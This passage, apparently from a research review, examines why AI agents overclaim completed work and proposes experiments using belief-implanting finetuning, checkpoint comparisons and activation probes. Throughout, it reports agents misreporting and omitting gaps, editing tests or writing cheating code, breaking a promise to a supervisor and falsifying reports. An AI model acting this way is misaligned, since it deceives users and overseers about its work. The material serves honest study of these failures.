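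The measure can also miss an overclaim entirely. If an agent plans to read all 40 files, reads only 25 and then reports "I reviewed all 40 files", the measure counts all three as reading. The report's one claim then matches both the plan and the log, so repair is zero.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to check whether individual claims were true, but it agreed with a human coder only slightly more than chance would predict. They therefore draw no conclusion from its estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported. Their hand-checked examples include clear overclaims. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched the test files but never run a test.

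### How much of the correlation is built in

The correlation between divergence and repair follows partly from the formulas that define them, though the paper doesn't point this out.

If divergence is zero, the log contains every step of the plan in order. Anything the report has in common with the plan is then also in the log, in the same order, so repair can't be positive, whatever the report contains.

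The limit relaxes gradually as divergence grows. The log lacks |P| × divergence steps of the plan, so the report can match at most that many more steps in the plan than in the log. This gives

repair ≤ divergence × |P| / |R|.

With the typical plan of six steps and report of four claims, a session with a divergence of 0.1 can have a repair of at most 0.15. In the example with the untested file, the limit is 1/3 × 3/3 = 1/3, and repair was equal to it.

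Average repair doesn't always rise when the limit does, but it can rise even if the reports are unrelated to the sessions. Suppose two agents each plan to read and then write, and each report makes one claim, picked at random from reading, writing and testing.

| | Log: read, write, test | Log: read, read, read |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average match with the plan | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Average match with the log | 1 | 1/3 |
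| Average repair | −1/3 | +1/3 |

Repair rises with divergence even though both reports are random, because the log with only reading matches almost everything poorly, including the plan and the report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked whether the lengths of the three sequences explained their result, but the slope barely changed, at 0.731. That check can't rule out this problem, because both logs in the table have the same length.

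A shuffled baseline would show how much of the slope is built into the way repair is calculated. Researchers would pair each session's plan and log with a report from another session, preferably one with the same number of claims and a similar task. They would then recompute repair, measure its slope against divergence, and repeat the process many times with different pairings. If the shuffled reports gave an average slope of 0.3, for example, about 0.47 of the original 0.771 would remain to be explained. If they gave a slope near 0.77, the original slope would not be evidence that reports follow plans.

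The baseline probably wouldn't explain everything. A report that listed only things the agent did, in the order it did them, would match the log, so its repair could not be positive. The positive values at high divergence mean that many reports include something missing from the log or change the order of events.

The report may resemble the plan for other reasons, though. If a user asks an agent to fix a bug and run the tests, the plan and the report may both repeat the request. The way the researchers classified actions could also create a false resemblance. They classified plans and reports by their wording, but tool calls by the tool and command. If "check the settings" counted as reading in the plan and the report, but the agent checked them with a command that counted as something else, both divergence and repair would rise. An experiment that removes the plan but keeps the request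 and the log would avoid both problems.

### What happens when the plan disappears

An agent's software sometimes removes a plan by accident when it shortens a long transcript (called compaction). Woolford and Suzuki studied one case in detail in *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026). A user wanted to copy text from a coding program called Pi without picking up stray spaces and line breaks. The agent, which ran on Qwen3.8-27B, decided in its reasoning to modify Pi's copy function. The software compacted the transcript before the agent had written any code. Afterwards, the agent built a workaround and wrongly told the user that its original approach was impossible.

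The researchers restarted the session many times from just before the compaction and changed how the software shortened the transcript. They then checked whether the agent's finished code used the original approach.

| What the agent could see afterwards | Runs that kept the original approach |
|---|---|
| The full history | 15 of 15 |
| Its own messages word for word, plus a tool for searching the history, including its reasoning | 24 of 35 |
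| The same, but without access to its earlier reasoning | 40 of 70 |
| A summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |
| A shorter automatic digest, with a search tool | 12 of 35 |

An earlier decision can therefore strongly affect what an agent does later, as long as enough of the text remains. Here the effect was useful because the agent's original approach worked and was closer to what the user had asked for.

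The decision also had an effect when the agent could no longer read it. The agent had stated it only in its reasoning, yet 40 of 70 runs without that reasoning kept the approach. Woolford and Suzuki think the decision persisted through the agent's later messages and tool calls. For instance, the agent had written that it would check how extensions connected to the program's interface, which made sense only if it was considering the original approach. Of the runs that later quoted or paraphrased this sentence, 75% kept the approach, compared with 45% of the others. An experiment that deletes only the line "read all 40 files" would therefore leave much of the plan in place if the agent had also written "15 files to go" after file 25.

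Compaction can also replace an open question with a false conclusion. In all 35 summaries, the model wrote something negative about changing the copy function, and in 26 it wrote flatly that this couldn't be done, although the agent had concluded the opposite. Some agents then treated this as their own finding, and one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no official way to do it. However, the Qwen runs showed no clear link between the content of a summary and whether the agent kept its approach. With another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, every summary described the work as a finished investigation that had found no such method, and the agent kept the approach in none of the 20 runs.

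The same kind of error could lead an agent to overstate its work in a file review. If a summary recorded the agent's plan to "read all 40 files" as already done, the agent could repeat the claim in good faith.

Woolford and Suzuki studied only one task, and they measured whether agents kept to an approach, not whether their reports were true. Compaction also removes much more than the plan. If compaction changed how often agents overclaimed, the cause could equally be the missing plan or the missing record of which files they had opened.

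## Changing the reward, or what the model believes about it

An agent that overclaims to earn a high score should stop if it comes to believe that the grader rewards candour. An agent that overclaims to please its user should respond instead to new beliefs about users, and one that overclaims out of habit should not respond to either kind of belief. Researchers can now change these beliefs and compare the results. They can also change the reward by retraining the model, but retraining can alter a habit too, and it usually changes much else about the model.

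### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, change a model's beliefs with a method they call *contrastive synthetic document finetuning*. They write thousands of invented news articles, memos and textbooks that take some false claim for granted, then train the model on them. The model comes to treat the claim as true, much as if it had learned it in pretraining. The documents describe what somebody rewards or prefers, but never show an AI acting on that preference, because the model might then just copy the behaviour.

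Stating the claim in the prompt would be simpler, but the model might not believe it, or might recognise that it is being tested. In one of the researchers' examples, a model chose what users wanted because it expected graders to reward that choice.

The method is contrastive because it trains two copies of the same model on opposite claims. In one experiment, the first copy learned that OpenAI's automatic grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy learned the reverse. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about users, and then both wrote code for the same tasks. The first copy should write more comprehensions than the second if the model follows the grader, and fewer if it follows users. If the model has a fixed style, the two copies should write alike.

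### Why a belief about one authority is ambiguous

Suppose the researchers had taught a model only that the grader prefers comprehensions, and the model began to write more of them. It might be trying to get a higher score. Or it might have inferred that graders reward comprehensions because users like them, and be trying to serve the user.

Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem, which they call *belief transfer*, in their early experiments. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU regulation requiring comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with EU law and switched to comprehensions. Every model they tried changed its behaviour by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers couldn't tell whom a model was trying to please. Telling the model that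 two authorities want opposite things blocks this inference.

Experiments that change an agent's instructions have the same weakness. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave coding agents 20 small tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the written specification. The instructions said that a task would be accepted when all tests passed. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, either by editing the tests or by writing code that gave the wrong answer only in the contradictory case. Ozer and Nti then added one sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a test that contradicts it, and none of the seven models tested cheated in any of 280 attempts. This fix is simple, at least when someone has foreseen the conflict. But the added sentence may have changed what the agents believed the user wanted, what they believed would count as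 success, or both.

### Measuring the gap

Let R(G wants f, D wants not-f) be the share of outputs that have some feature f, such as comprehensions, when a copy believes that the grader G wants f and the other authority D wants the opposite. Højmark and colleagues define the gap as

Δ = logit R(G wants f, D wants not-f) − logit R(G wants not-f, D wants f),

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

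The researchers use log-odds because differences in percentage points shrink near 0% and 100%. A model that already writes comprehensions 98% of the time can add at most two points, however strongly it responds to the grader. On the log-odds scale, a gap of 1 always means the odds are about 2.7 times as high under one set of beliefs as under the other. Log-odds are infinite at exactly 0% or 100%, so the researchers smooth each rate by adding one imaginary output with the feature and one without.

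### Checking the method on models trained to please someone

To test whether the method detects what it should, the researchers made three model organisms from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. One learned to please the grader, one to please users, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each, they told the original model to act on behalf of that authority and kept the runs where it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the authority appeared to be the model's own goal, and trained on the result.

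On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each of the three models was trained to please. For example, when the grader and users had opposing preferences, the model trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often if the grader was the one who preferred them. On three other coding evaluations, the method again worked for the model trained to please the grader and the one trained to please the leadership. It failed for the model trained to please users, whose average gap slightly favoured the grader on all three evaluations.

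Højmark and colleagues attribute the problem to the organism rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and tended to rank OpenAI's policies above users' requests. Asked directly whom it served, the user-pleasing organism named users on 82% of questions, while the other two organisms named their own authorities on 99% and 94%. The problem shrank with more training data, and training moved the gap towards users in every evaluation.

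This is plausible, but another of the paper's checks gives it less support. On 54 held-out tasks with conflicting requests, the user-pleasing organism took the user's side 72% of the time. The other two followed their own authorities about as often (67% and 70%). So it had evidently learned to please users in some settings, and the method failed to detect this in others. This gap matters for studying overclaims because approval-seeking is mainly about users. I wouldn't put much weight on a test of this kind that found no approval-seeking until someone had shown that it can detect a user-pleasing agent on the same tasks.

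### The results for o3

The researchers next applied the method to four checkpoints (versions saved during training) of OpenAI's o3. These came from a reinforcement learning run aimed at improving capabilities, with no safety training, so they differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of coding style (three), direction (two) and pair of authorities (six). The pairs were drawn from four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law.

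On average over 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, while the gaps between the other authorities changed much less. But the increase varied a lot between evaluations. It was clear on short Python tasks and much less certain on "Agentic Coding", a set of programming exercises in a realistic agent environment, which is probably the closest of the 14 to ordinary agent work. There the estimated probability of an increase was only 60–81%, depending on which authority opposed the grader.

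Later checkpoints also mentioned the contents of the documents more often in their reasoning, which could explain some of the increase. When the researchers kept only outputs that recalled the preferences correctly, the overall increase remained. However, on ten of the evaluations, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs.

They then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. In one test, the agent needs administrator rights to use an editing tool, but can get them only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. It can keep its promise and leave the task unfinished, or break the promise and finish. The table shows how often it broke its promise under each set of beliefs. The log-odds gaps are calculated from the rounded percentages.

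| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise were almost 70 times as high under the first set of beliefs as under the second. For the early checkpoint, they were about twice as high.

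The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewards completion as it did before seeing any documents. Only learning the opposite changed how often it did so. Perhaps reinforcement learning had already led the model to expect a reward for completion, so the documents with that claim added nothing new. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents than it had before. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty and promises made it more honest in general.

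A second test, in which the agent faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern. The gap was small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

These experiments measured broken promises and falsified logs, not ordinary overclaims. In both tests, dishonesty is the only way past an obstacle, whereas an agent that has opened 25 of 40 files can open the rest. The promise test also scored whether the agent used the forbidden tool, not whether its final report admitted this. In one transcript that the researchers chose as an illustration, the agent never told the user that it had broken its promise, which is closer to an omission than an overclaim. The documents also described situations much like the tests, in which an agent meets an obstacle and either secretly breaks a rule or admits failure. Beliefs learned this way may have less effect on tasks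 that resemble the documents less. All the o3 evidence comes from a single training run.

### Applying the method to unfinished work

The same method could test overclaims directly. One copy of an agent would learn that graders score reports of completed work highest, while users most value knowing what work remains. The other would learn that graders reward reports that disclose gaps, while users are happiest with a short assurance that everything is finished. Neither set of documents should describe anyone asking for false statements.

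Both copies would then write the final report for the same frozen transcript, in which the agent planned to read 40 files but opened 25. Otherwise, a copy that expected a reward for thoroughness might read more files, and the experiment would mix up changes in the work with changes in the reporting. The gap is now the log-odds of an overclaim in the first copy minus the log-odds in the second.

| What drives the overclaim | Grader rewards completion, users want gaps disclosed | Grader rewards disclosure, users want assurance | Gap |
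|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | More overclaims | Fewer | Positive |
| Approval-seeking towards users | Fewer | More | Negative |
| Completion bias, as a habit | No change | No change | Near zero |
| Plan commitment | No change | No change | Near zero |

For instance, if 60% of the first copy's reports and 20% of the second's were overclaims, the gap would be about 1.8 and the agent would look like a reward-seeker.

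A gap near zero would be the hardest result to interpret. It would fit both completion bias and plan commitment, and an experimenter would also have to remove the plan to tell them apart. It could also come from an agent that seeks both reward and approval, because the two effects would cancel. To check for this, researchers could separately test the grader and users against an authority that the agent mostly ignores, such as Højmark and colleagues' fictional EU law. If beliefs about the grader and beliefs about users each shifted the log-odds by 1.5, the shifts would cancel when the grader was set against users, but each would show up when tested against the ignored authority.

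The agent might also fail to use the documents at all. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, models often recalled the implanted beliefs when asked directly but didn't use them in a task, and the researchers suspect this happens more in complex environments. A test of overclaims would therefore need its own model organisms, such as one trained to overclaim only to users who like assurances and another trained to overclaim only when it expects the grader to reward it. If the test failed to detect these known causes, a null result for an ordinary agent would be very weak evidence against either one.

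A negative gap also needs careful interpretation, because an agent that discloses more after learning that users want disclosure may just be helpful. It would be more revealing if the second copy overclaimed more than a copy trained on documents about an unrelated topic, because it would then be making false statements that it expected users to like.

### What models learn from a flawed reward

Even a clear result from this test would describe only the finished model, not how training made it that way. To find that out, researchers have to change the training.

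Højmark and colleagues were able to do this on a small scale, using two models that Redwood Research had trained with a flawed reward and lent to them. The training rewarded code that passed its unit tests, regardless of how the model got it to pass. Both models learned to edit the tests. They also became more responsive to beliefs about the grader on short Python tasks. The average shift towards the style that the grader supposedly preferred rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

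The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned something broader than editing tests. This is evidence that an outcome reward can produce reward-seeking as well as habits. The large difference between the two models suggests that the amount of reward-seeking depends on the model and on details of the training.

The sycophantic models that falsified a checklist in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, by Denison and colleagues, may have learned to please people or just to score well by any means. To help decide which, researchers could reward one copy of a model for sycophancy and another for a trick that doesn't involve pleasing anyone, such as exploiting a bug in a test, then give both the same unfinished checklist. If both copies altered it equally often, that would suggest rewarding sycophancy has no special effect. If only the sycophantic copy altered it, that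 would support approval-seeking. Because Denison and colleagues built their environments to give models the opportunity to cheat, their result shows that sycophancy can lead to this kind of falsification, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied training environments closer to those developers use. As Smyth and colleagues summarise it, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned in much broader ways. Standard safety training with human feedback removed the misalignment in chat-like tests but not in tests where the model acted as an agent.

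If overclaiming behaves similarly, a developer could reward honest answers in conversation, see honesty scores improve, and ship an agent whose final reports are no more truthful than before. A fair test of retraining therefore has to measure the truthfulness of reports that agents write after long tasks. The finding also complicates the test of completion bias, in which a developer retrains a model with a grader that compares reports with transcripts. If overclaims persisted, the original training might still have caused them, because the retraining may not have generalized as widely.

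### Rewarding an honest admission

OpenAI's training on impossible tasks after o3 changed the reward for admitting failure. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) uses a mathematical model of training to compare this kind of remedy with two others. In its example, a developer trains an agent on programming problems, some of them unsolvable, and rewards code that passes automated tests. One alternative is to withhold the reward whenever a monitor catches the agent cheating. This can favour agents that hide their cheating, while the monitor keeps reporting success. The other is to remove every exploit that earns a reward, so hiding brings no advantage. That works on every task with a solution, but developers rarely know all the exploits.

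The remaining option is to keep the penalty and also reward the agent for correctly reporting that a task can't be solved. This gives the agent a new incentive to call a hard task impossible and collect the reward. Suppose that solving a task earns 1 point but takes effort worth 0.4 points, and that an "unsolvable" report earns 0.8 points unless a check shows it to be false. If the developer checks a share k of these reports, a false one earns 0.8 × (1 − k) points on average. Solving the task earns 0.6 points after effort, so it is the better choice only if k is above 25%.

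File reviews carry a similar risk. An agent rewarded for admitting gaps might open 25 files, say so, and stop. Its report would be honest, but the review would still be incomplete. Anyone who tries this remedy should measure how much of the work the agent completes as well as how truthfully it reports what it did.

The GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete OverclaimBench runs, so OpenAI's training does not seem to have solved the problem. Smyth and colleagues also publish totals for each model, so these models can be compared with the three Claude models they tested.

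| Incomplete runs | GPT-5.6 models | Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaim | 106 (48.4%) | 123 (65.1%) |
| Omission | 99 (45.2%) | 15 (7.9%) |
| Admission | 14 (6.4%) | 51 (27.0%) |
| Total | 219 | 189 |

The GPT-5.6 models made explicit false claims less often than the Claude models, but were far more likely not to mention the gap. Training that punished false statements without rewarding disclosure in ordinary tasks might produce this pattern. But this is only a guess, because the two families also differ in the rest of their training and ran in different software.

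The training may also have helped, but Smyth and colleagues had no copy of GPT-5.6 trained without the impossible tasks to compare it with. The training may have taught a narrower lesson than OpenAI intended. In an impossible task, something outside the agent's control stops it, such as a missing file, whereas in OverclaimBench only the agent's own decision stops it. A model could learn to report a broken tool without learning to report that it gave up early.

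Ozer and Nti's results suggest that impossible tasks also still lead some models to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of its 120 attempts and clearly explained the conflict between the test and the specification in only 19 of those. The three models that cheated in the main experiment recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of cases, but clearly disclosed it in their reports in 27%. Two Claude models working on the same tasks never cheated.

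OpenAI's own figures are much lower. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledges that the models are more prone than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. But the most common type of misbehaviour appeared in only about 0.25% of a sample of real coding tasks from OpenAI employees, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. OverclaimBench's 93.6% is higher partly because it covers only incomplete runs. But the GPT-5.6 models misled in 205 of all 300 of their OverclaimBench runs (68%), so most of the difference must come from the tasks and from how OpenAI detects and classifies misbehaviour.

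### Scoring honesty separately

OpenAI has also trained models to write a *confession* after their main answer, with separate rewards for an honest confession and for the task. The confessions rarely omitted misbehaviour, according to *Split Personality Training* (2026), which proposes a different way to get honest reports from a model.

Separating the rewards removes the penalty for admitting a gap. In the 40-file example, an agent that confesses to leaving 15 files unread loses nothing on its task score. But if the task grader accepts the false claim in its main report that it read all 40, the agent can earn one reward for the claim and another for confessing to it. On its own, this training gives the agent no reason to make its main report more honest, so users benefit only if they or their software read the confession.

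Confessions could still help with the diagnosis. If an agent's confession correctly lists the unread files, lost information can't explain the overclaim, and the plan in the agent's transcript doesn't force it to repeat the claim in everything it writes. Confessions are less informative about approval-seeking and reward-seeking, because an agent with either disposition should confess freely once its reader or grader values candour.

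A more informative experiment would reward one copy of an agent for honesty in a separate confession and another for honesty in its final report. If only the second copy stopped overclaiming in its report, this would show that agents learn what to write in each place from what earns a reward there. That would fit a habit or reward-seeking better than a general lack of honesty. Because confession training changes the same weights the model uses for its ordinary work, researchers would also need to check that neither copy had become worse at the task.

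### Comparing checkpoints from open models

Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain o3, but a few developers publish their models after each stage of training. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 are both trained first to imitate good answers, then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Researchers could give the same unfinished transcripts to the checkpoint from each stage. A jump in overclaims after the preference stage would suggest that preference training causes them, while a jump after the last stage would suggest outcome rewards do. If the rate was already high after the first stage, the model might have picked up the habit, or a tendency to match its plan, from the examples it imitated.

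Several groups have used such checkpoints to study sycophancy, and their results show how hard it is to tell which training stage is responsible. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and a smaller model. After imitation alone, every model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that preference training made one form of sycophancy in OLMo 3 more than twice as common. Both groups tested the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3.

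| Test on OLMo 3 | After imitation | After preference training | After outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged (Blank and colleagues) | 12% | 32% | Little change |
| Abandons a correct answer after rebuttals (Yang, Zehr and colleagues) | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion (Yang, Zehr and colleagues) | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Protects the user's self-image (Yang, Zehr and colleagues) | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

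The studies in the first two rows measured nearly the same thing, but Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and challenged the model once, while Yang, Zehr and colleagues used maths and medical questions and up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals. An increase that is obvious under mild pressure may be hard to see when strong pressure already makes the model give in most of the time.

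The third row shows that agreement with users' opinions rose by about 2 points during preference training and by nearly 12 during the outcome-reward stage. Outcome rewards may therefore teach approval-seeking as well as completion bias.

The data used at each stage can matter more than the type of training. For about half of the pairs in OLMo 3's preference stage, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a much smaller Qwen model, and no person chose between them. On Blank and colleagues' test, the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. When they trained OLMo only on pairs of this kind, its sycophancy rate was 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate was 0.6%, well below its level before this training. Yet they found no sycophantic agreement in the data, and most of the pairs contained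 no exchange in which it could have occurred.

Tülu 3's preference data came from a varied pool of models, and its rate fell slightly at the same stage. The rate more than doubled when Blank and colleagues rebuilt the data from the two Qwen models. A rise in overclaims after preference training would therefore not show that human approval caused it. The model could have picked up the tendency from whichever model wrote the preferred answers, even if none of those answers reported on unfinished work.

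The effect of each stage may also depend on the stages before it, because each starts from the model that the previous one produced. Suppose that 30% of a model's reports are overclaims after imitation, 40% after preference training, and 70% after outcome rewards are added. The rate rose 30 points in the last stage. If outcome rewards applied directly after imitation would have raised it only from 30% to 45%, then half of those 30 points depended on the preference training. Researchers can't test for this with the released checkpoints, because none comes from a model that skipped preference training.

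The models' starting points can also complicate comparisons. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) notes that OLMo 3's Instruct model starts from a checkpoint of its reasoning model, Think, so it inherits some of Think's training. The study also includes OLMo's "RL-Zero" runs, which apply reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. These runs help isolate the effect of outcome rewards, but a model that has never learned to follow instructions may write final reports that are hard to compare with those of the other models.

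For many model families, even fewer training stages can be compared. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares 13 checkpoints from five families, but for Llama, Qwen and Mistral it includes only the pretrained and finished models. Any difference between the two could come from any stage after pretraining.

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by training the branches themselves. They would start from one imitation checkpoint and give one copy preference training, another outcome rewards, a third both, a fourth both in the opposite order, and a fifth neither. All of the copies would train on attempts at the same file reviews, so that only the source of the reward differed. In preference training, the reward would come from readers who compare final reports, and in outcome training it would come from a program that counts real flaws. The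 models would have to be able to carry out a long review, which may rule out the smallest open ones. Researchers would also need to repeat each branch several times, since two runs of the same training can produce models that behave differently.

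## What internal representations can and cannot show

Changing an agent's beliefs shows only how its reports change. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine the numbers it computes while it writes. These might show whether an agent that has opened only 25 of 40 files has any internal record of the unread files when it claims to have read them all. Working out why it hides the omission is much harder. The closest studies so far examine sycophancy and reasoning about graders rather than overclaims.

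### Three kinds of evidence that the agent knows

The easiest evidence to collect is the agent's written reasoning. If it contains "15 files left, but I'll wrap up here", the later claim to have read all 40 is not an honest mistake. The absence of such a line is much weaker evidence that the mistake was honest. Højmark and colleagues tested two checkpoints of o3 on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking. The checkpoints wrote about the grader in their reasoning in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, they took such actions without any written reasoning about the grader.

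Researchers can also ask the agent. Greenblatt, in the essay for Redwood Research, found that agents usually admit the gap at once. Anthropic reports a similar result in its system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It gave Claude models problems whose answers had leaked into places the models could reach. Models that had seen the answers admitted it in the vast majority of cases when asked in a follow-up message. But Mythos 5 failed to report the leak in about 25% of episodes even when instructed to.

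But the question may prompt the agent to check its work for the first time. The record of opened files is in its input, so it can compare that record with the task when asked, even if it didn't while writing its report. Greenblatt himself says it is unclear whether the agent had this understanding readily available. The question also implies that something is missing, and agents sometimes concede errors they didn't make. To measure how often this happens, researchers could ask the same question of agents that had read all 40 files. Suppose 90% of the agents that had left files unread admitted a gap, but so did 30% of those that had read everything. An admission would then be only three times as likely from an agent with unread files as from one without.

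A model's *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes for each token, can provide evidence from the moment it writes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a case where a user asked about an image that wasn't there. The model invented a description, and its reasoning never acknowledged that the image was missing. But a pattern in its activations that Anthropic had labelled "missing attachment" was active during that reasoning. In another case, a pattern labelled "not legitimate" was active when the model dropped a correct claim because the user objected.

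Anthropic calls such cases "knowing dishonesty", but adds that the dishonesty isn't necessarily strategic. The labels on internal patterns are also interpretations. An active "missing attachment" pattern suggests that the model detected that the image was missing, but not that it weighed this fact and decided to hide it.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic mainly used a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that translates activations into short descriptions in words. In one transcript, an agent that had to search a knowledge base exhaustively made one tool call, declared that there were no relevant papers, and stopped. The tool's descriptions mentioned "token budget exhaustion", although the agent had 2.43 million tokens left. In a long programming session, the descriptions mentioned tiredness when the agent decided to wind down, but the agent's visible text never did. Anthropic warns that the tool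 can hallucinate, and that a description may reflect a mere association. Even if these descriptions are right, they explain only why the agent stopped early, not why it would report falsely about it.

If the agent knew about the gap, that would rule out an honest mistake but none of the three explanations. An agent could know about the 15 unread files and still claim to have read 40 to please its reader, out of habit, or because it gives its plan more weight than the record. Ignorance would be slightly more informative because it fits plan commitment well, since the agent might have repeated the plan without consulting the record. But an agent that wants to give good news might also avoid checking.

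### Probes, directions and steering

To look for a property such as "the agent has left files unread", researchers first collect activations from examples with and without it. They can then train a *linear probe*, which gives each number in the activation a weight and adds up the results. If h is the activation, w the list of weights and b a constant, the usual formula is

P(property present) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))),

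where w·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding the products. Training chooses the w and b that best separate the two groups.

The *difference in means* is simpler and requires no training:

w = average h with the property − average h without it.

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands. If the averages were (3, 1) for agents with unread files and (1, 1) for agents without, w would be (2, 0). A new activation of (2.5, 4) would score 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 = 5. The midpoint between the two averages scores 4, so the new activation falls on the side of the agents with unread files.

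Either method gives a direction, which researchers can use for *steering*. They add a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model is running:

h′ = h + αw.

A positive α strengthens the property and a negative one weakens it. In the example, α = −0.5 turns (2.5, 4) into (1.5, 4), which scores 3 and falls on the other side of the boundary. If the model then behaves differently, the direction affects its behaviour. A probe alone can't show this, because it may detect information that the model never uses.

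Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, show how large the difference can be. They asked two small models factual questions, then had the user express doubt. They trained probes to recognise when a model abandoned a correct answer, and steered the models against the directions the probes found. They did this in attention heads, which move information between tokens, and in MLP layers, which process each token separately. The table shows how often the models answered correctly after the user expressed doubt.

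| Change to the model | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 53.6% | 49.3% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| Probe direction, MLP layers | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Random direction, MLP layers | 45.1% | 42.0% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 48.1% | 48.2% |

In Gemma, probes on the MLP layers were up to 97.3% accurate, but steering with the probes' directions left the model less accurate than steering with random directions. Steering the attention heads worked much better, although a plain instruction did almost as well in Llama. The most influential heads attended strongly to the user's expressions of doubt. Nobody expresses doubt in OverclaimBench, so these heads may have little to do with overclaims there.

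### Telling kinds of sycophancy apart

Vennemeyer and colleagues used differences in means to compare three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They worked with simple arithmetic and factual statements.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for true and false agreement were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, though it rose somewhat again in the last layers. Between layers 20 and 30, the directions separated the two kinds of agreement almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.97. The direction for praise stayed nearly unrelated to both throughout.

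Steering confirmed that the model used these differences. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model accept more false claims but barely changed how often it accepted true ones or praised the user. Subtracting the direction for genuine agreement mainly reduced agreement with true claims. The pattern also appeared in two smaller models, and it remained after the researchers removed what each direction shared with the others.

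Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement mostly didn't make the model reject true claims, which it should have done if the direction simply made the model say false things. This suggests that the direction doesn't only mark statements the model knows to be false, but Vennemeyer and colleagues say the relation between sycophantic agreement and honesty remains an open question.

The result suggests a test for overclaims. An agent could write "I reviewed all 40 files" after opening 25 files or all 40, but its activations may differ between the two cases, and a probe could look for this difference. The transcripts also differ, because one contains 15 more tool results, so a probe that only measured transcript length would score well. Researchers would need to pad the shorter transcript with other material and check the probe on tasks with different numbers of files. Even a successful probe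 would only detect that the agent knew it had skipped files, which does not establish that it wanted to please the user.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, come closer to separating motives. They distinguish agreeing out of warmth, to win approval through flattery, and to avoid conflict. They tested Gemma 2 on 948 situations involving social pressure, each under four system prompts, with one persona for each motive and one neutral prompt. To remove the effect of the situation, they subtracted the activation under the neutral prompt from the activation under each persona.

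The responses were often hard to tell apart. A judge model that saw only the text identified the right category 57.8% of the time. It recognised 72% of the flattering responses but only 18.7% of those meant to avoid conflict. Probes on the activations were 100% accurate from layer 14, the earliest layer the researchers examined.

This perfect score may show only that the probes detected the persona instructions in the model's input, and not a motive that the model had formed. The researchers repeated the test without personas, using situations that created the different pressures themselves, and probes at layer 18 still reached 96.7%. But the situations had to differ between motives, so a probe could have learned to recognise group pressure or a threat of conflict from the text. Probes trained on one set-up worked poorly on the other until the researchers corrected for a constant shift caused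 by the personas, after which accuracy reached 81.7% at layer 22. This suggests that the two kinds of probe have something in common, but the researchers had no model with a known motive of its own to check either kind against.

Jain and colleagues also added their directions to a neutral run, which recovered 98% of the change in behaviour for flattery, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing the directions from a run with a persona had less than 7% of the effect of blanking out the whole layer, apparently because the model stores the same information in several places. Adding a direction can therefore produce a behaviour even when the behaviour doesn't depend on that direction.

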